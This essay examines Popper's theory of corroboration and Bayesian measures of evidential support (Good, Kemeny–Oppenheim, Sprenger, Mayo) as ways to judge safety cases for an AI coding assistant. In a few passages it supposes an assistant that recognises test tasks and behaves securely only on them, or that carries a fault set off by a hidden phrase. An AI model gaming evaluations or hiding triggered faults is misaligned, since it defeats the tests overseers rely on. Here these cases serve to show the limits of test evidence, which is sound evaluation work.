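Even if each task has a 99.99% chance of going well, the chance that 10,000 will all go well is about 37%, and for 100,000 it is about 1 in 22,000. Popper notes that the list need not be infinite, since a very long one gives practically the same result. He concludes that corroboration cannot be a probability, because laws that have passed severe tests are corroborated to a positive degree.

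The independence premise is the one to question. Popper defends it by saying that any other assumption would introduce a kind of after-effect, as if one case causally influenced the next. That would be a hypothesis about the world, which he thinks has no place in a purely logical theory of probability. But Savage's objection to Popper's penny applies here too. If results are independent, 1,000 clean ones would leave the chance of a vulnerable output on the next task the same as before testing. Popper accepted that probabilities of this kind do not change with experience, but he held that we still learn, because a hypothesis becomes better corroborated as it passes new tests.

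It is strange to assume that a trained assistant's answers on different tasks are independent. The same network produces every answer, so a habit of checking inputs, or of not checking them, will show up on many tasks. A company can suspect this without knowing anything about the particular network.

Batens argues that assuming cases are independent is no more "logical" than assuming some dependence between them. Every way of distributing prior probability over the possible outcomes implies some degree of dependence, and independence is only one of the many options. Popper had used David Hume's argument, that past experience cannot justify conclusions about unobserved cases, against people who assume dependence. Batens replies that the argument works equally well against people who assume independence.

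Batens also shows that the independence assumption causes trouble for corroboration itself. Suppose the first hundred individuals anyone observes all have a certain property. One hypothesis is that every individual has it, and a rival is that the first hundred have it and all the rest lack it. If each individual is as likely to have the property as to lack it, the two hypotheses have the same prior probability, and both fit the observations. Popper's later measure of corroboration then gives them the same degree. In the company's case, "safe on every task" would be no better corroborated than "safe on these 1,000 tasks and on no others". Popper could make a rule against hypotheses of the second sort, but as Batens says, the rule would not follow from deductive logic, and Popper wanted testing to need only deductive logic.

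Jeffreys's lump of prior probability is a way of rejecting the independence premise. If the company puts a lump of 0.01 on "never fails" and spreads the rest evenly over all failure rates, the probability that the first n tasks all go well is

0.01 + 0.99/(n + 1)

As n grows, this falls towards 0.01 and never reaches zero. The tasks are no longer independent, because their successes may all have a common cause.

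Popper objected that the lumps of probability would soon run out, because infinitely many laws fit any given set of observations and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Wrinch and Jeffreys's solution was to arrange the laws in order of simplicity and give each a smaller probability than the one before, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Popper replied that this order is inconsistent. It makes "All planets move in circles" more probable than "All planets move in ellipses" because it is simpler, but a circle is a kind of ellipse, so the law of circles entails the law of ellipses and cannot be more probable.

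This is true, but Wrinch and Jeffreys can avoid the problem by dividing the prior between alternatives that exclude one another. They might give 0.3 to circles and 0.2 to ellipses that are not circles. The law of ellipses, which allows both, then has a probability of 0.5, and the law of circles has less, as logic requires. Popper knew that Jeffreys had something like this in mind, because he quotes Jeffreys's remark that half the prior of a more complicated law is assigned to the value that reduces it to the simpler one. Popper warned that this rule could lead to contradictions for laws with several adjustable quantities. Perhaps it could if used as a general method, but a company does not need a general method to set a prior for one claim about one assistant.

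So the argument seems to show that a zero probability follows from assuming independence, not that a positive prior is a mistake. It leaves open whether anybody has a good reason for a positive prior, which is the harder question for a trained network. The argument also applies only to endless lists of claims. "The failure rate is below 1 in 1,000" and "the next 10,000 uses will be clean" are not such lists, and even Laplace's uniform prior gives both a positive probability.

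### Claims with more content

Another of Popper's arguments does not assume that any probability is zero. It starts from an undisputed rule: if one claim entails another, the first cannot be more probable than the second, whatever the evidence. Popper adds that a claim with more content can be wrong in more ways, and so is open to more tests. The claim with more content can therefore be better corroborated than a claim it entails, even though it can never be more probable, so degree of corroboration and probability must be different things.

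Popper compares Fresnel's theory of light, which covers only light, with Maxwell's, which also covers electromagnetism. Most physicists would call Maxwell's theory the better tested, because experimenters have tested it in fields where Fresnel's makes no predictions. But Maxwell's theory also has more ways to be false.

A safety claim can be narrow or broad in the same way. The assistant is "safe in English" if it never writes vulnerable code when the request is in English, and "safe in every language" if the same holds for all twenty languages that the company supports. Suppose the company sets 50 tasks in English and 950 in the other languages, and the assistant passes them all. Any of the 1,000 tasks could have refuted "safe in every language", but only 50 could have refuted "safe in English", so on Popper's account the broad claim has passed the more severe test.

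Some invented priors show what happens to the probabilities. Suppose that before the tests there was

- a 20% chance that the assistant was safe in every language
- a 30% chance that it was safe in English but faulty in all the others
- a 50% chance that it was faulty in all twenty.

Suppose also that a faulty assistant fails 1% of the tasks in each affected language. The 1,000 passes then raise the probability of "safe in every language" from 0.2 to 0.9998, and that of "safe in English" from 0.5 to 0.9999. The broad claim's probability rises more because it starts lower, but it remains below the narrow claim's, and no further tests could raise it above.

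Popper concluded from this that anyone who wanted only high probabilities would go as little as possible beyond the evidence, and would do best to assert nothing. He wrote that "a high probability is the dubious reward for saying very little, or nothing". Scientists do the opposite, in his view, because they want theories that explain a lot. Popper also thought that Keynes had given researchers conflicting advice about how to make a generalisation probable. Keynes advised them to keep it narrow and also to collect instances that differ widely, but instances from widely different fields usually belong to a broad generalisation. For example, a company that claims safety only in English, rather than in twenty languages, has less room to vary its tests.

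The argument is valid, and its conclusion that corroboration and probability can rank two claims differently seems hard to deny. It is less clear that a safety case should follow Popper's preference for bold claims, because the best claim may well be the weakest one that is sufficient for the decision. A company that plans to offer the assistant only to English speakers needs only the claim "safe in English". Claiming safety in all twenty languages would give the regulator more to check and the company more ways to be wrong.

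Batens explains the difference by separating theoretical from applied science. A theorist chooses between hypotheses partly for their content, but people who have to act want to be as certain as they can. A doctor treating a dying patient will allow for as many hypotheses as possible instead of betting on the most interesting one, and a gambler would rather bet on two outcomes than on one at the same odds. Batens therefore thinks probability suits applied science and something like corroboration suits theory. A safety case is used to decide how to act, so by his reasoning probability suits it better.

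Batens also mentions an engineer who designs a bridge to hold more weight than it will need to carry. The bold claim about its strength is useful even though nobody has to rely on all of it. If the bridge has to carry 40 tonnes, passing a test at 60 tonnes is better evidence that it can do so than passing one at 40. A company could likewise test its assistant on harder attacks than it expects from users, and then claim only that the assistant resists ordinary ones.

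Popper's warning still applies to claims that are too weak. He refused to give any positive corroboration to fortune-tellers' typical prophecies, because they are so cautious and imprecise that they would probably come true anyway. Similarly, "The assistant is safe when used responsibly" could become highly probable if the company counted every use that led to harm as irresponsible. The weakest claim is the right one only if it is strong enough to support deployment, and the company can't judge that from the claim's probability alone.

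Popper's argument also concerns how testable a claim is, which may differ from how well people have tested it. If all 1,000 tasks had been in English, "safe in every language" would still be more testable than "safe in English", but both claims would have passed the same tests.

### The die and the clean record

Popper's third argument, which he claimed was a "mathematical refutation", concerns a single throw of a fair die. Before the throw, "six" has a probability of 1/6 and "not six" has a probability of 5/6. Someone then reports that the number is even. Three numbers remain possible, so the probability of "six" rises to 1/3 and that of "not six" falls to 2/3.

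The report supports "six", since it makes it more probable, and it undermines "not six". Popper takes it to be beyond dispute that if evidence supports one claim and undermines another, it cannot support the second more than the first, just as an object that is not warm cannot be warmer than one that is. But "not six" still has the higher probability after the report. Measuring support by this probability therefore leads to the absurd conclusion that the report supports "not six" more than it supports "six".

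The same thing happens with a short record of passed tests. In this example, the assistant is flawless if it never writes vulnerable code and flawed otherwise. The prior probability that it is flawless is 0.01, as before, and it passes 50 tests.

| Claim | Evidence | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die shows six | The number is even | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| The die does not show six | The number is even | 5/6 | 2/3 |
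| The assistant is flawless | 50 tests passed | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| The assistant is flawed | 50 tests passed | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The 50 passes have made "flawless" 34 times as probable as it was and reduced the probability of "flawed" by a third. But the assistant is still almost twice as likely to be flawed as flawless. The two claims become equally probable only after 98 passes.

In another of Popper's examples, a counter is equally likely to be blue, green, red or yellow, and you learn that it is blue or yellow. The probability of "blue or green" stays at 1/2, and so does the probability of "blue or red". Together the two claims mean that the counter is blue, and the probability of blue rises from 1/4 to 1/2. If support means a rise in probability, the evidence supports the combination of the two claims but neither claim separately. Support in this sense cannot be a probability, because a combination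 of claims is never more probable than either of its parts.

These examples are awkward for Popper's view that universal laws have zero probability. If "the assistant is flawless" had zero probability, no evidence could raise it, so the claim could never have support in the sense used in the die argument. Where neither probability is zero, evidence raises the probability of a claim exactly when the claim raises the probability of the evidence. Popper saw the problem, and for laws he relies on the second condition, that the claim raises the probability of the evidence. Fifty clean results then support "flawless" because they would be certain if it were true and are not certain otherwise. Vincent observes that Popper's refutation therefore rests on a criterion of support that Popper accepts only with a proviso.

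### High probability and raised probability

Popper's main target by this time was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) developed a theory of logical probability in the tradition of Keynes and Jeffreys. Carnap had translated Popper's German term for degree of corroboration as "degree of confirmation", and then used the phrase for the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. Popper at first accepted the translation because he thought the choice of words was unimportant, but he later decided that it mattered in this case.

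Carnap's book uses "confirm" in two senses. The degree of confirmation is the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence, but evidence also confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability. Gemes traces this second definition through the book in *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*. In the die example, the evidence raises the probability of "six", but "not six" is still more probable. The apparent contradiction disappears when the two senses have different names.

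The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a defender of Carnap, made a reply of this kind in 1955. According to Popper, he said that the criticism was purely verbal and that Carnap had anticipated all of it. Popper pointed out that both premises of the die argument are in Carnap's book, including the remark about warm and warmer, and concluded that Carnap's theory contradicted itself. He thought that people had confused a quantity with the amount by which it changes, and that the same confusion had occurred in the history of the concepts of velocity and acceleration. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour is going faster than one travelling at 20, even if the first is braking and the second is speeding up.

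The comparison with cars supports Carnap as much as Popper, because it shows only that drivers need to know which quantity an instrument displays, not that speed is a bad measure. Batens accordingly finds that the ordinary notion of confirmation mixes two ideas, how certain a hypothesis is and how far the facts have supported it. If we know nothing about Mars except that it exists, we might give the sentence "there are living beings on Mars" a probability of 1/5, but it would sound odd to say that anything had confirmed the sentence to that degree.

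The message of a safety case can reverse depending on which sense of "confirmed" it uses. Suppose a company calls a claim confirmed once its probability is above 0.6. Gemes notes that, on definitions like this, evidence can lower the probability of a hypothesis and still confirm it. By the company's standard, the 50 clean tests would confirm that the assistant is flawed, because they lower the probability of a flaw only to 66%. If the company instead used "confirmed" for any rise in probability, it could announce that the tests had confirmed the assistant to be flawless, when the chance of that was only 34%.

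Another weakness of raised probability is that evidence can make a claim more probable without making each of its parts more probable. In Gemes's example, learning that Ken is in Sydney raises the probability that Ken is in Sydney and the moon is blue, but not the probability that the moon is blue. Suppose that faults in English and in Welsh are independent, and that "flawless" has a prior of 0.01 in each language. Fifty passes in English raise the probability of "flawless in English and in Welsh" from 0.0001 to 0.0034. That is a 34-fold rise, as large as the one for English alone, yet the probability of "flawless in Welsh" stays at 0.01. Gemes proposes that evidence really confirms a claim only when it raises the probability of every part of the claim's content, and he defines "part" more strictly than logicians generally do. He compares confirmation that does not extend to the parts with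 what Popper's followers call corroboration, a report on past performance that implies nothing about the future.

Popper's die example establishes only part of his conclusion, that the degree to which tests have supported a claim is a different quantity from the claim's probability. Carnap's defenders could accept this and give up only an ambiguous word. The example does not show that hypotheses lack probabilities or that those probabilities are useless, and Popper himself needed the probabilities of "six" and "not six" to make his point.

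The argument also doesn't show that probabilities cannot express support. Batens shows that Popper's measures of corroboration can be rewritten as relations between a hypothesis's prior and posterior probabilities, provided the prior is not zero. Modern Bayesians, whose theory the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* describes as largely Carnap's with degrees of belief in place of logical probabilities, can report both the prior and the posterior. They can say, for example, that the tests raised the probability that the assistant is flawless from 0.01 to 0.34, which shows both how much the tests support the hypothesis and how much doubt remains.

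Popper's distinction is useful to anyone reading a safety case that gives only the probability of safety after the evidence. A company might report 0.95 after passing 1,000 tests, after starting at 0.95 and running no tests, or after starting at 0.99 and finding something worrying. Popper complained that the probability after the evidence depends heavily on the probability before it, which has nothing to do with the tests.

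### Two formulas that nearly agree

Although Popper doubted that numerical degrees of corroboration would be of much practical use, he did calculate one for the simplest case. After a universal law has passed n severe tests, he gives its degree of corroboration as

n/(n + 2)

He gets this by comparing two probabilities of a clean record. If the law is true, a clean record is certain. If nobody assumes anything about the law, he takes the probability of n passes out of n to be 1/(n + 1), as Laplace did. Popper divides the difference between the two by their sum:

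(1 − 1/(n + 1)) / (1 + 1/(n + 1)) = n/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability of passing the next test. The table shows the two formulas alongside the probability that the assistant never fails, again with a lump of 0.01.

| Tests passed | Popper's degree of corroboration | Laplace's chance of passing the next test | Probability of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
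| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.91 |

Popper suspected that this resemblance was why Laplace's results had seemed right to so many people, who had mistaken a measure of testing for a probability. The formulas differ most before any tests have been run, when Laplace's rule gives a law an even chance of passing its first test but the law has no corroboration.

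After 1,000 tests the two figures differ by only 0.001, but they mean different things. The figure from Laplace's rule is 0.001 short of 1, which is the chance that the next task goes wrong, whereas the 0.002 shortfall in Popper's figure is not the chance of anything. A high degree of corroboration can also accompany a low probability. After 50 passes the degree of corroboration is 0.96, yet the assistant is still more likely to be flawed than flawless.

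Popper meant n to include only severe tests, so the formula need not conflict with his view that corroboration does not depend on a count of passes. The user has to decide separately which tests are severe. If someone had entered all their passed emissions tests, the Volkswagen diesels would have scored as well as cars that were not rigged to pass. Popper called this calculation very crude for non-statistical theories.

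The formula also depends on a choice of prior, even though corroboration was supposed not to need one. The figure of 1/(n + 1) comes from Laplace's assumption that every proportion of passes is equally likely. Batens points out that a distribution once favoured by Carnap gives the same result, and that deductive logic requires neither distribution. In the simplest version of his zero-probability argument, Popper treats each case as an independent toss of a fair coin. If he had done so here, the probability of n passes would have been 1/2ⁿ, and the degree of corroboration would have reached 0.998 after ten tests instead of 1,000.

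## Measuring support in numbers

Popper's n/(n + 2) is a special case of a general measure of corroboration that he published in 1954, so he had no objection to numbers as such. His die example shows that a number can measure support without being a probability. Given the report that the throw was even, his measure is 0.375 for "six" and about −0.18 for "not six". The signs are right, since the report supports "six" and counts against "not six". But the figures cannot be probabilities, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1.

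Philosophers and statisticians have proposed many other measures of support. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, review several of them for use in safety cases. Four measures matter here. If C is the claim that a system is safe and E is the result that it passed a test, they are:

- The Keynes ratio, P(C | E) / P(C), which is how many times more probable the claim has become. Many authors use its logarithm.
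- Good's weight of evidence, 10 × log₁₀ [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)], in units called decibans.
- The measure of John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, [P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)].
- Popper's measure, [P(E | C) − P(E)] / [P(E | C) + P(E) − P(E and C)].

On the last two measures, evidence that refutes the claim scores −1 and irrelevant evidence scores 0. The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure reaches 1 if an unsafe system could not have passed, but Popper's can't go above 1 − P(C). He wanted this ceiling so that only claims with a lot of content, which he equated with improbability, could be highly corroborated.

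Suppose a safe system always passes and the prior probability of safety is 0.5. With a miss rate of 0.1, the probability of a pass is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so Popper's measure is (1 − 0.55) / (1 + 0.55 − 0.5), or 0.43. The table gives all four measures for this case and two others.

| | Prior 0.5, miss rate 0.1 | Prior 0.5, miss rate 0.9 | Prior 0.01, miss rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes ratio | 1.8 | 1.05 | 9.2 |
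| Good (decibans) | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Kemeny–Oppenheim | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Popper | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Posterior probability of safety | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The test log would say "passed" in every column, but with a miss rate of 0.9, a pass gives very little support on any of the measures. The coding assistant's 1,000 clean tests have a miss rate of about 0.9 if a faulty assistant fails only once in 10,000 tasks.

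Good's measure and the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure use only the chances that a safe and an unsafe system would pass, so a company and a regulator who disagree about the prior can still agree on both values. They would report different values of the Keynes ratio and of Popper's measure, which depend on the prior. Oddly, a regulator with a prior of 0.01 would report a higher degree of corroboration than a company with a prior of 0.5, although both accept the same miss rate.

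In the last column, as with the 50 passes earlier, the claim is strongly supported but still improbable. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a medical test with the same numbers. The test detects every case of a disease that 1% of people have, but it also comes out positive for 10% of healthy people. People who hear that someone has tested positive put the chance of disease at 85% on average, though it is about 9%. Psychologists usually treat this as a failure to consider how rare the disease is. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people are in effect reporting how strongly the result supports the diagnosis. The Kemeny–Oppenheim figure of 0.82 is close to the average answer, though that may be a coincidence.

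### Adding weights of evidence

Good's measure is practical because weights from separate tests can be added. *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (Good, 1950) credits the mathematician Alan Turing with the idea of borrowing a logarithmic unit, the decibel, from acoustics. Adding the weight of evidence to the prior odds, expressed on the same scale, gives the posterior odds.

Good's example is a hat containing ten fair dice and a loaded one that shows a six a third of the time. Someone draws a die at random, so the odds that it is loaded start at 1 to 10, or −10 decibans. Each six adds about 3 decibans, because a six is twice as likely from the loaded die, and any other number subtracts about 1. Eight sixes in nine throws add 23 decibans, which brings the total to 13, or odds of 20 to 1 that the die is loaded.

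The coding assistant's 1,000 clean tests provide 44 decibans of evidence against a fault that occurs once in 100 tasks, but only 4.3 against one that occurs once in 1,000 and 0.43 against one that occurs once in 10,000.

Weights add up like this only if the results are independent, both for a safe system and for an unsafe one. They usually aren't when some faults are easier to find than others. Suppose an unsafe system is equally likely to have a fault with a miss rate of 0.1 or one with a miss rate of 0.9. The overall miss rate is 0.5, so one pass is worth 3 decibans. A second pass on a similar test adds only 0.9 decibans, because an unsafe system that passed the first test probably has the fault that is harder to find. Good's measure therefore needs a prior for the different kinds of fault, even though it needs none for safety.

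Turing also proved a theorem that limits how often strong evidence can mislead. If a hypothesis is false, an experiment multiplies its odds by 1 on average. For example, if a test passes every safe system and has a miss rate of 0.1, one unsafe system in ten passes, which multiplies its odds of safety by 10. The other nine fail, which reduces their odds to zero.

The theorem assumes that the miss rate is correct. Good warns that people often compare hypotheses in pairs and forget that there may be others. If the die from the hat showed 60 sixes in 60 throws, we would naturally conclude that someone had swapped it for one that always shows a six. Similarly, a record with no failures from an assistant of a kind that normally makes mistakes might suggest that it can recognise a test.

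### Sprenger's impossibility results

Popper wanted degree of corroboration to reflect both how well a claim had predicted the results and how much the claim said. Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, proved that no formula of the usual kind can do both. He starts from weaker versions of Popper's own requirements and some closely related ones. Writing c(C, E) for the degree to which E corroborates C, his conditions are:

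- Formality: c(C, E) depends only on P(E | C), P(E) and P(C).
- Weak law of likelihood: suppose claims A and B cannot both be true. If P(E | A) ≥ P(E | B) and P(E | not A) ≤ P(E | not B), and the two sides differ in at least one of these, then c(A, E) > c(B, E).
- Screened-off evidence: if D is independent of E, of C and of the two together, then c(C, E and D) = c(C, E).
- Irrelevant conjunctions: if C entails E, and X is a further claim with no bearing on E, then c(C and X, E) ≤ c(C, E).
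- Weak informativity: a more probable claim does not always do better. In at least one case, P(E | A) = P(E | B) > P(E) and ½ ≥ P(A) > P(B), yet c(A, E) ≤ c(B, E).
- Strong informativity: the same, but with c(A, E) < c(B, E), so that the less probable claim does strictly better.

Sprenger proves that formality, the weak law of likelihood and weak informativity cannot all hold. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the assistant has no fault (claim A) and a 10% chance that its only fault is one set off by a phrase that appears in no test (claim B). The remaining 50% covers ordinary faults with a miss rate of 0.1. A and B predict a pass equally well, since each makes it certain. But the chance of a pass is 0.25 if A is false and 0.5 if B is false, because the alternatives to B include A. The weak law of likelihood therefore makes A better corroborated. In general, if two incompatible claims make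 the evidence equally likely, and more likely than it would otherwise be, the law makes the more probable claim better corroborated. Formality extends this result to claims that overlap, because it allows only three probabilities to affect the score. This rules out the exception that weak informativity requires.

Sprenger's other theorem is that formality, screened-off evidence, irrelevant conjunctions and strong informativity cannot all hold. The proof goes roughly as follows.

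1. Suppose the tester also records that a coin landed heads. This halves both P(E | C) and P(E), but as irrelevant evidence it must leave the degree of corroboration alone. So for a given prior, only the ratio of the two probabilities matters.
2. Any case in which a less probable claim does better can therefore be rescaled into one in which both claims entail the evidence.
3. In a case like that, adding an irrelevant claim to the more probable one can produce a claim with the same three probabilities as the less probable one.
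4. By the condition on irrelevant conjunctions, this longer claim cannot do better, which contradicts strong informativity.

The condition on irrelevant conjunctions is hard to give up. Suppose that, in the case in the first column of the table, the company extends its claim to "the assistant is safe and its manual has no spelling mistakes", with an independent 50% chance that the manual has none. Popper's measure drops from 0.43 to 0.35 and Good's from 10 decibans to 4. The Keynes ratio stays at 1.8, so the company could add any number of untested claims without lowering its score on that measure.

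Sprenger also finds that Popper's own measure rises with the prior when P(E | C) and P(E) are fixed. For example, if P(E) is 0.55 and a safe system is certain to pass, the measure rises from 0.29 for a prior of 0.01 to 0.43 for a prior of 0.5. Greater content therefore doesn't by itself raise a claim's score, except when the evidence proves the claim. In the table, the lower prior goes with the higher score because the miss rate is fixed at 0.1, so P(E) falls along with the prior. The table is the right comparison for two people who disagree about one claim. For two claims facing the same evidence, Sprenger's comparison is right because P(E) is the same for both.

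A follower of Popper can answer that a claim with more content can gain more support by predicting the evidence better. In the earlier example with twenty languages, "safe in every language" made the clean record certain, while "safe in English" gave it only a 40% chance. Popper's measure gives the broad claim 0.80 and the narrow one 0.50, although the broad claim is less probable. The theorems rule out an extra reward for content only when two claims predict the evidence equally well.

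A safety case may not need such a reward. The claim about the hidden phrase is less probable than the claim of no fault, so it has more content by Popper's standard, but no assessor would want to give it a higher score for that. Sprenger objects that without informativity, corroboration may become another name for evidential support. That would be a loss for Popper's philosophy of science, but perhaps not for a safety case, which can state the scope of its claim in words and report the support separately.

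Popper thought no formula could express his demand for sincere attempts at refutation, but his followers cannot use that demand to avoid the theorems. Sprenger accepts the demand and holds that a measure describes corroboration once the demand has been met.

Sprenger prefers to give up formality and compare a claim with its best-performing rival instead of with all its rivals lumped together. For a safety claim, the best-performing rival is the fault that the tests are least likely to catch. In the example with two equally likely kinds of fault, one pass would then be worth 0.5 decibans instead of 3. If a hidden phrase is among the possibilities, a pass would be worth nothing. Sprenger leaves the details to later work, but a safety case could already report a separate figure for each kind of fault.

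### Where Popper's probabilities come from

Popper's measure contains P(E) and P(C), which he said were logical probabilities. In *A Problem for Popper*, the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom asks how anyone could find out their values. Keynes could answer that people perceive some logical relations directly, and he did not need every probability to have a number. Rowbottom expects Popper to reject both ideas, and to accept equal probabilities for evenly supported alternatives only as a rule of thumb. Counting the possible worlds in which a claim is true does not help, because there may be infinitely many where it is true and infinitely many where it is false. If the probabilities are merely personal, what counts as impressive evidence may become a matter of convention or whim.

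Popper had seen part of the difficulty. He argued that logic alone can't settle how to spread probability over a measurable quantity such as length, because the answer changes with the scale of measurement. He later thought he had solved this for statistical reports by treating every proportion of passes as equally likely, which gave him n/(n + 2).

But the same difficulty arises with failure rates. Engineers often think of them in powers of ten. If the company gives equal probability to each factor of ten between 1 and 1 in a million, the chance of 1,000 clean tests is 0.46 instead of 0.001. The degree of corroboration for "never fails" then drops from 0.998 to 0.37. The test record provides no reason to prefer either figure.

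Rowbottom's solution, in *Intersubjective corroboration* (2008), is to treat the probabilities as intersubjective, which roughly means they are degrees of belief that a group shares. This interpretation is associated with the philosopher Donald Gillies. A company and its regulator could agree on the probabilities before testing, which would stop either side from choosing them to suit the result. But the degree of corroboration would then depend partly on an agreement, and Popper had hoped for something more objective.

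Rowbottom's other objection concerns Popper's view that universal laws have zero probability. P(E | C) is usually defined as P(E and C) / P(C), which becomes 0/0 if P(C) is zero. Popper knew this and built a version of the probability calculus in which P(E | C) is 1 whenever C entails E, even if P(C) is zero. Rowbottom nevertheless concludes, in *Popper’s measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013), that the measure is inapplicable if universal statements have zero probability on any evidence we might have. He finds a similar problem in Popper's definition of testability by content. One difficulty is that if content is 1 − P(C), then "safe in English" and "safe in every language" both have a content of exactly 1, provided each covers an unlimited number of tasks.

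Popper could avoid the objection by allowing laws a positive probability, but this would mean abandoning one of his main arguments against Keynes and Jeffreys. Rowbottom himself had defended a version of that argument in *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws* (2006), arguing that it needs only some laws to have zero probability on any finite evidence and does not require an infinite universe.

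Popper later proposed comparing laws of zero probability by how many observations it takes to refute them. The fewer it takes, the more content the law has, so the law of circular orbits has more content than the law of elliptical orbits. This method can't distinguish the two language claims, because a single vulnerable output in English refutes both. A follower of Popper could still say that "safe in every language" forbids everything that "safe in English" forbids, and more. That ranks the claims without numbers, and Popper regarded corroboration as essentially comparative.

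### Deciding whether evidence is weighty enough

Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, uses some of these measures to evaluate the strength of evidence and arguments. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), lists them among the method's key elements. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that logic can check the steps from one claim to another, but the step from evidence to a claim needs probability. A high P(C | E) may only reflect a high prior, so reviewers ask how much difference the evidence made, and accept the evidence if its weight passes some threshold.

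Reviewers need to choose the right claim before they measure support for it. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what the evidence measured from what would be useful to know. During the Second World War, American analysts found more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselages of returning aircraft than in their engines. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the counts came only from aircraft that had survived, so engine hits were probably the ones that brought aircraft down, and the higher count for the fuselage was a poor reason to put armour there. In the case of the coding assistant, the company found no vulnerable code in 1,000 outputs, but it wants to know whether customers will get secure code. The tests may be overwhelming evidence for the claim about those outputs but weak evidence for the claim about customers.

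Bloomfield and Rushby also use the Keynes ratio to choose what evidence to collect next. If the company already has evidence E₁ and adds E₂, then

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The gain is largest when E₂ is unlikely given E₁ alone but likely if the claim is also true. After many passed tests, another pass is likely anyway, so it adds little support. In the example with two equally likely kinds of fault, a system that has passed once has a 94% chance of passing again if the prior probability of safety was 0.5. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest looking for a different sort of evidence, such as an analysis of the code.

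Reviewers can calculate the Keynes ratio in two ways, because P(C | E) / P(C) always equals P(E | C) / P(E). Suppose a reviewer says that the tests raised the probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.9, a ratio of 1.8. When asked separately, the same reviewer puts the assistant's overall chance of passing, without assuming that it was safe or unsafe, at 95%. That limits the ratio to about 1.05, so the reviewer has to revise at least one of these judgements. To use Good's measure, the reviewer must also estimate how likely the result would be if the claim were false.

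*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this approach to advanced AI and likewise suggests that experts can benefit from considering several measures. It also reports that Bloomfield and Rushby found that every measure can be written in terms of P(C | E) and P(C) alone, but this overstates their finding. One of Carnap's measures, P(C and E) − P(C) × P(E), also depends on P(E), and Bloomfield and Rushby avoid measures of this kind because irrelevant evidence can change the score.

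Bloomfield and Rushby advise against making any numerical value a rigid criterion for accepting evidence. They prefer reviewers to apply the ideas informally and to use numbers for "what if" experiments that sharpen their judgement or suggest a sensible threshold. Different measures can rank the same cases differently, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect them to agree when evidence is strong.

That expectation may be too optimistic. A test with a miss rate of 0.01 on a claim with a prior of 0.5 provides 20 decibans of support, while the test in the last column of the table provides 10. Their Keynes ratios are in the opposite order, at 2.0 and 9.2. Choosing one correct measure doesn't easily resolve the disagreement either, because the philosopher Peter Broessel has shown that no single measure makes all the important arguments in Bayesian confirmation theory valid.

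Fixed thresholds can also give absurd results. The Keynes ratio cannot exceed 1/P(C), so a rule that required a ratio of at least 2 would reject all evidence for any claim with a prior above 0.5, even a pass on a test that no unsafe system could pass. A rule that required 10 decibans would accept the evidence in the last column of the table, even though the system still has a 91% chance of being unsafe. If a reviewer raised that test's estimated miss rate from 0.1 to 0.15, the weight of the same pass would fall to 8.2 decibans, below the threshold.

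## When a passed test is a severe test

A safety case needs good grounds for its estimated miss rates, because a small change in one can decide whether the evidence passes a threshold. Followers of Popper need such grounds too, because a test that most unsafe systems would pass is not severe. Popper gave no method for establishing miss rates, and Deborah Mayo thinks this is why his school has made so little progress.

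### Popper's severity and Mayo's

Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, begins with what she calls the severity principle. Results that agree with a claim are evidence for it only if they come from a serious attempt to refute it. She thinks people accept this because they take a serious attempt to be one that would almost certainly have uncovered an error. On her account, Popper actually required something weaker:

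- the claim entails the result, or fits it in some other way
- none of the existing rivals to the claim predicts that result.

Mayo keeps the first condition, but in place of the second she requires that a false claim would probably have failed the test.

Suppose the only rival hypothesis anyone has proposed is that the coding assistant writes vulnerable code on 1% of tasks. That rival does not predict 1,000 clean results, so both of Popper's conditions hold. Then a reviewer suggests that the assistant might recognise test tasks and write secure code only for those. The new rival predicts the same clean record, so the second condition no longer holds, although the tests have not changed. On Mayo's definition, the tests were never severe against that possibility, whether or not anyone had thought of it.

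If a safe system always passes, the severity of a set of tests against a particular kind of fault is 1 minus the miss rate. The miss rates given earlier therefore give the company's 1,000 tests a severity of 0.99996 against a fault that appears once in 100 tasks, but only 0.10 against one that appears once in 10,000. No single figure covers every possible fault. However, Mayo allows a claim to mean only that one specific error is absent, so a safety case can address the possible errors one at a time.

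Mayo's main objection is to critical rationalists, as Popper's followers call themselves, who hold that it is reasonable to believe whichever claim has best survived serious criticism. But a claim can be the best tested only because nobody has tested any other, or because its rivals have had even worse tests. Mayo argues that if a method often selects false claims as "best tested", the fact that it selected a claim is no reason to believe that claim.

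The philosopher Alan Musgrave defended the rule in 1999 by separating reasons for believing a claim from reasons for thinking it true. Pascal's wager, one of his examples, gives a reason to believe in God but no evidence that God exists. Mayo grants the distinction but asks what people gain by believing the best-tested claims. Ordinary statistical tests also accept or reject hypotheses without giving them probabilities, but statisticians trust these tests only if they seldom accept false hypotheses. Musgrave gave no assurance that his rule would seldom lead people to accept false claims. By Mayo's account, he conceded that his defence was circular and that people could defend principles he considered crazy in the same way.

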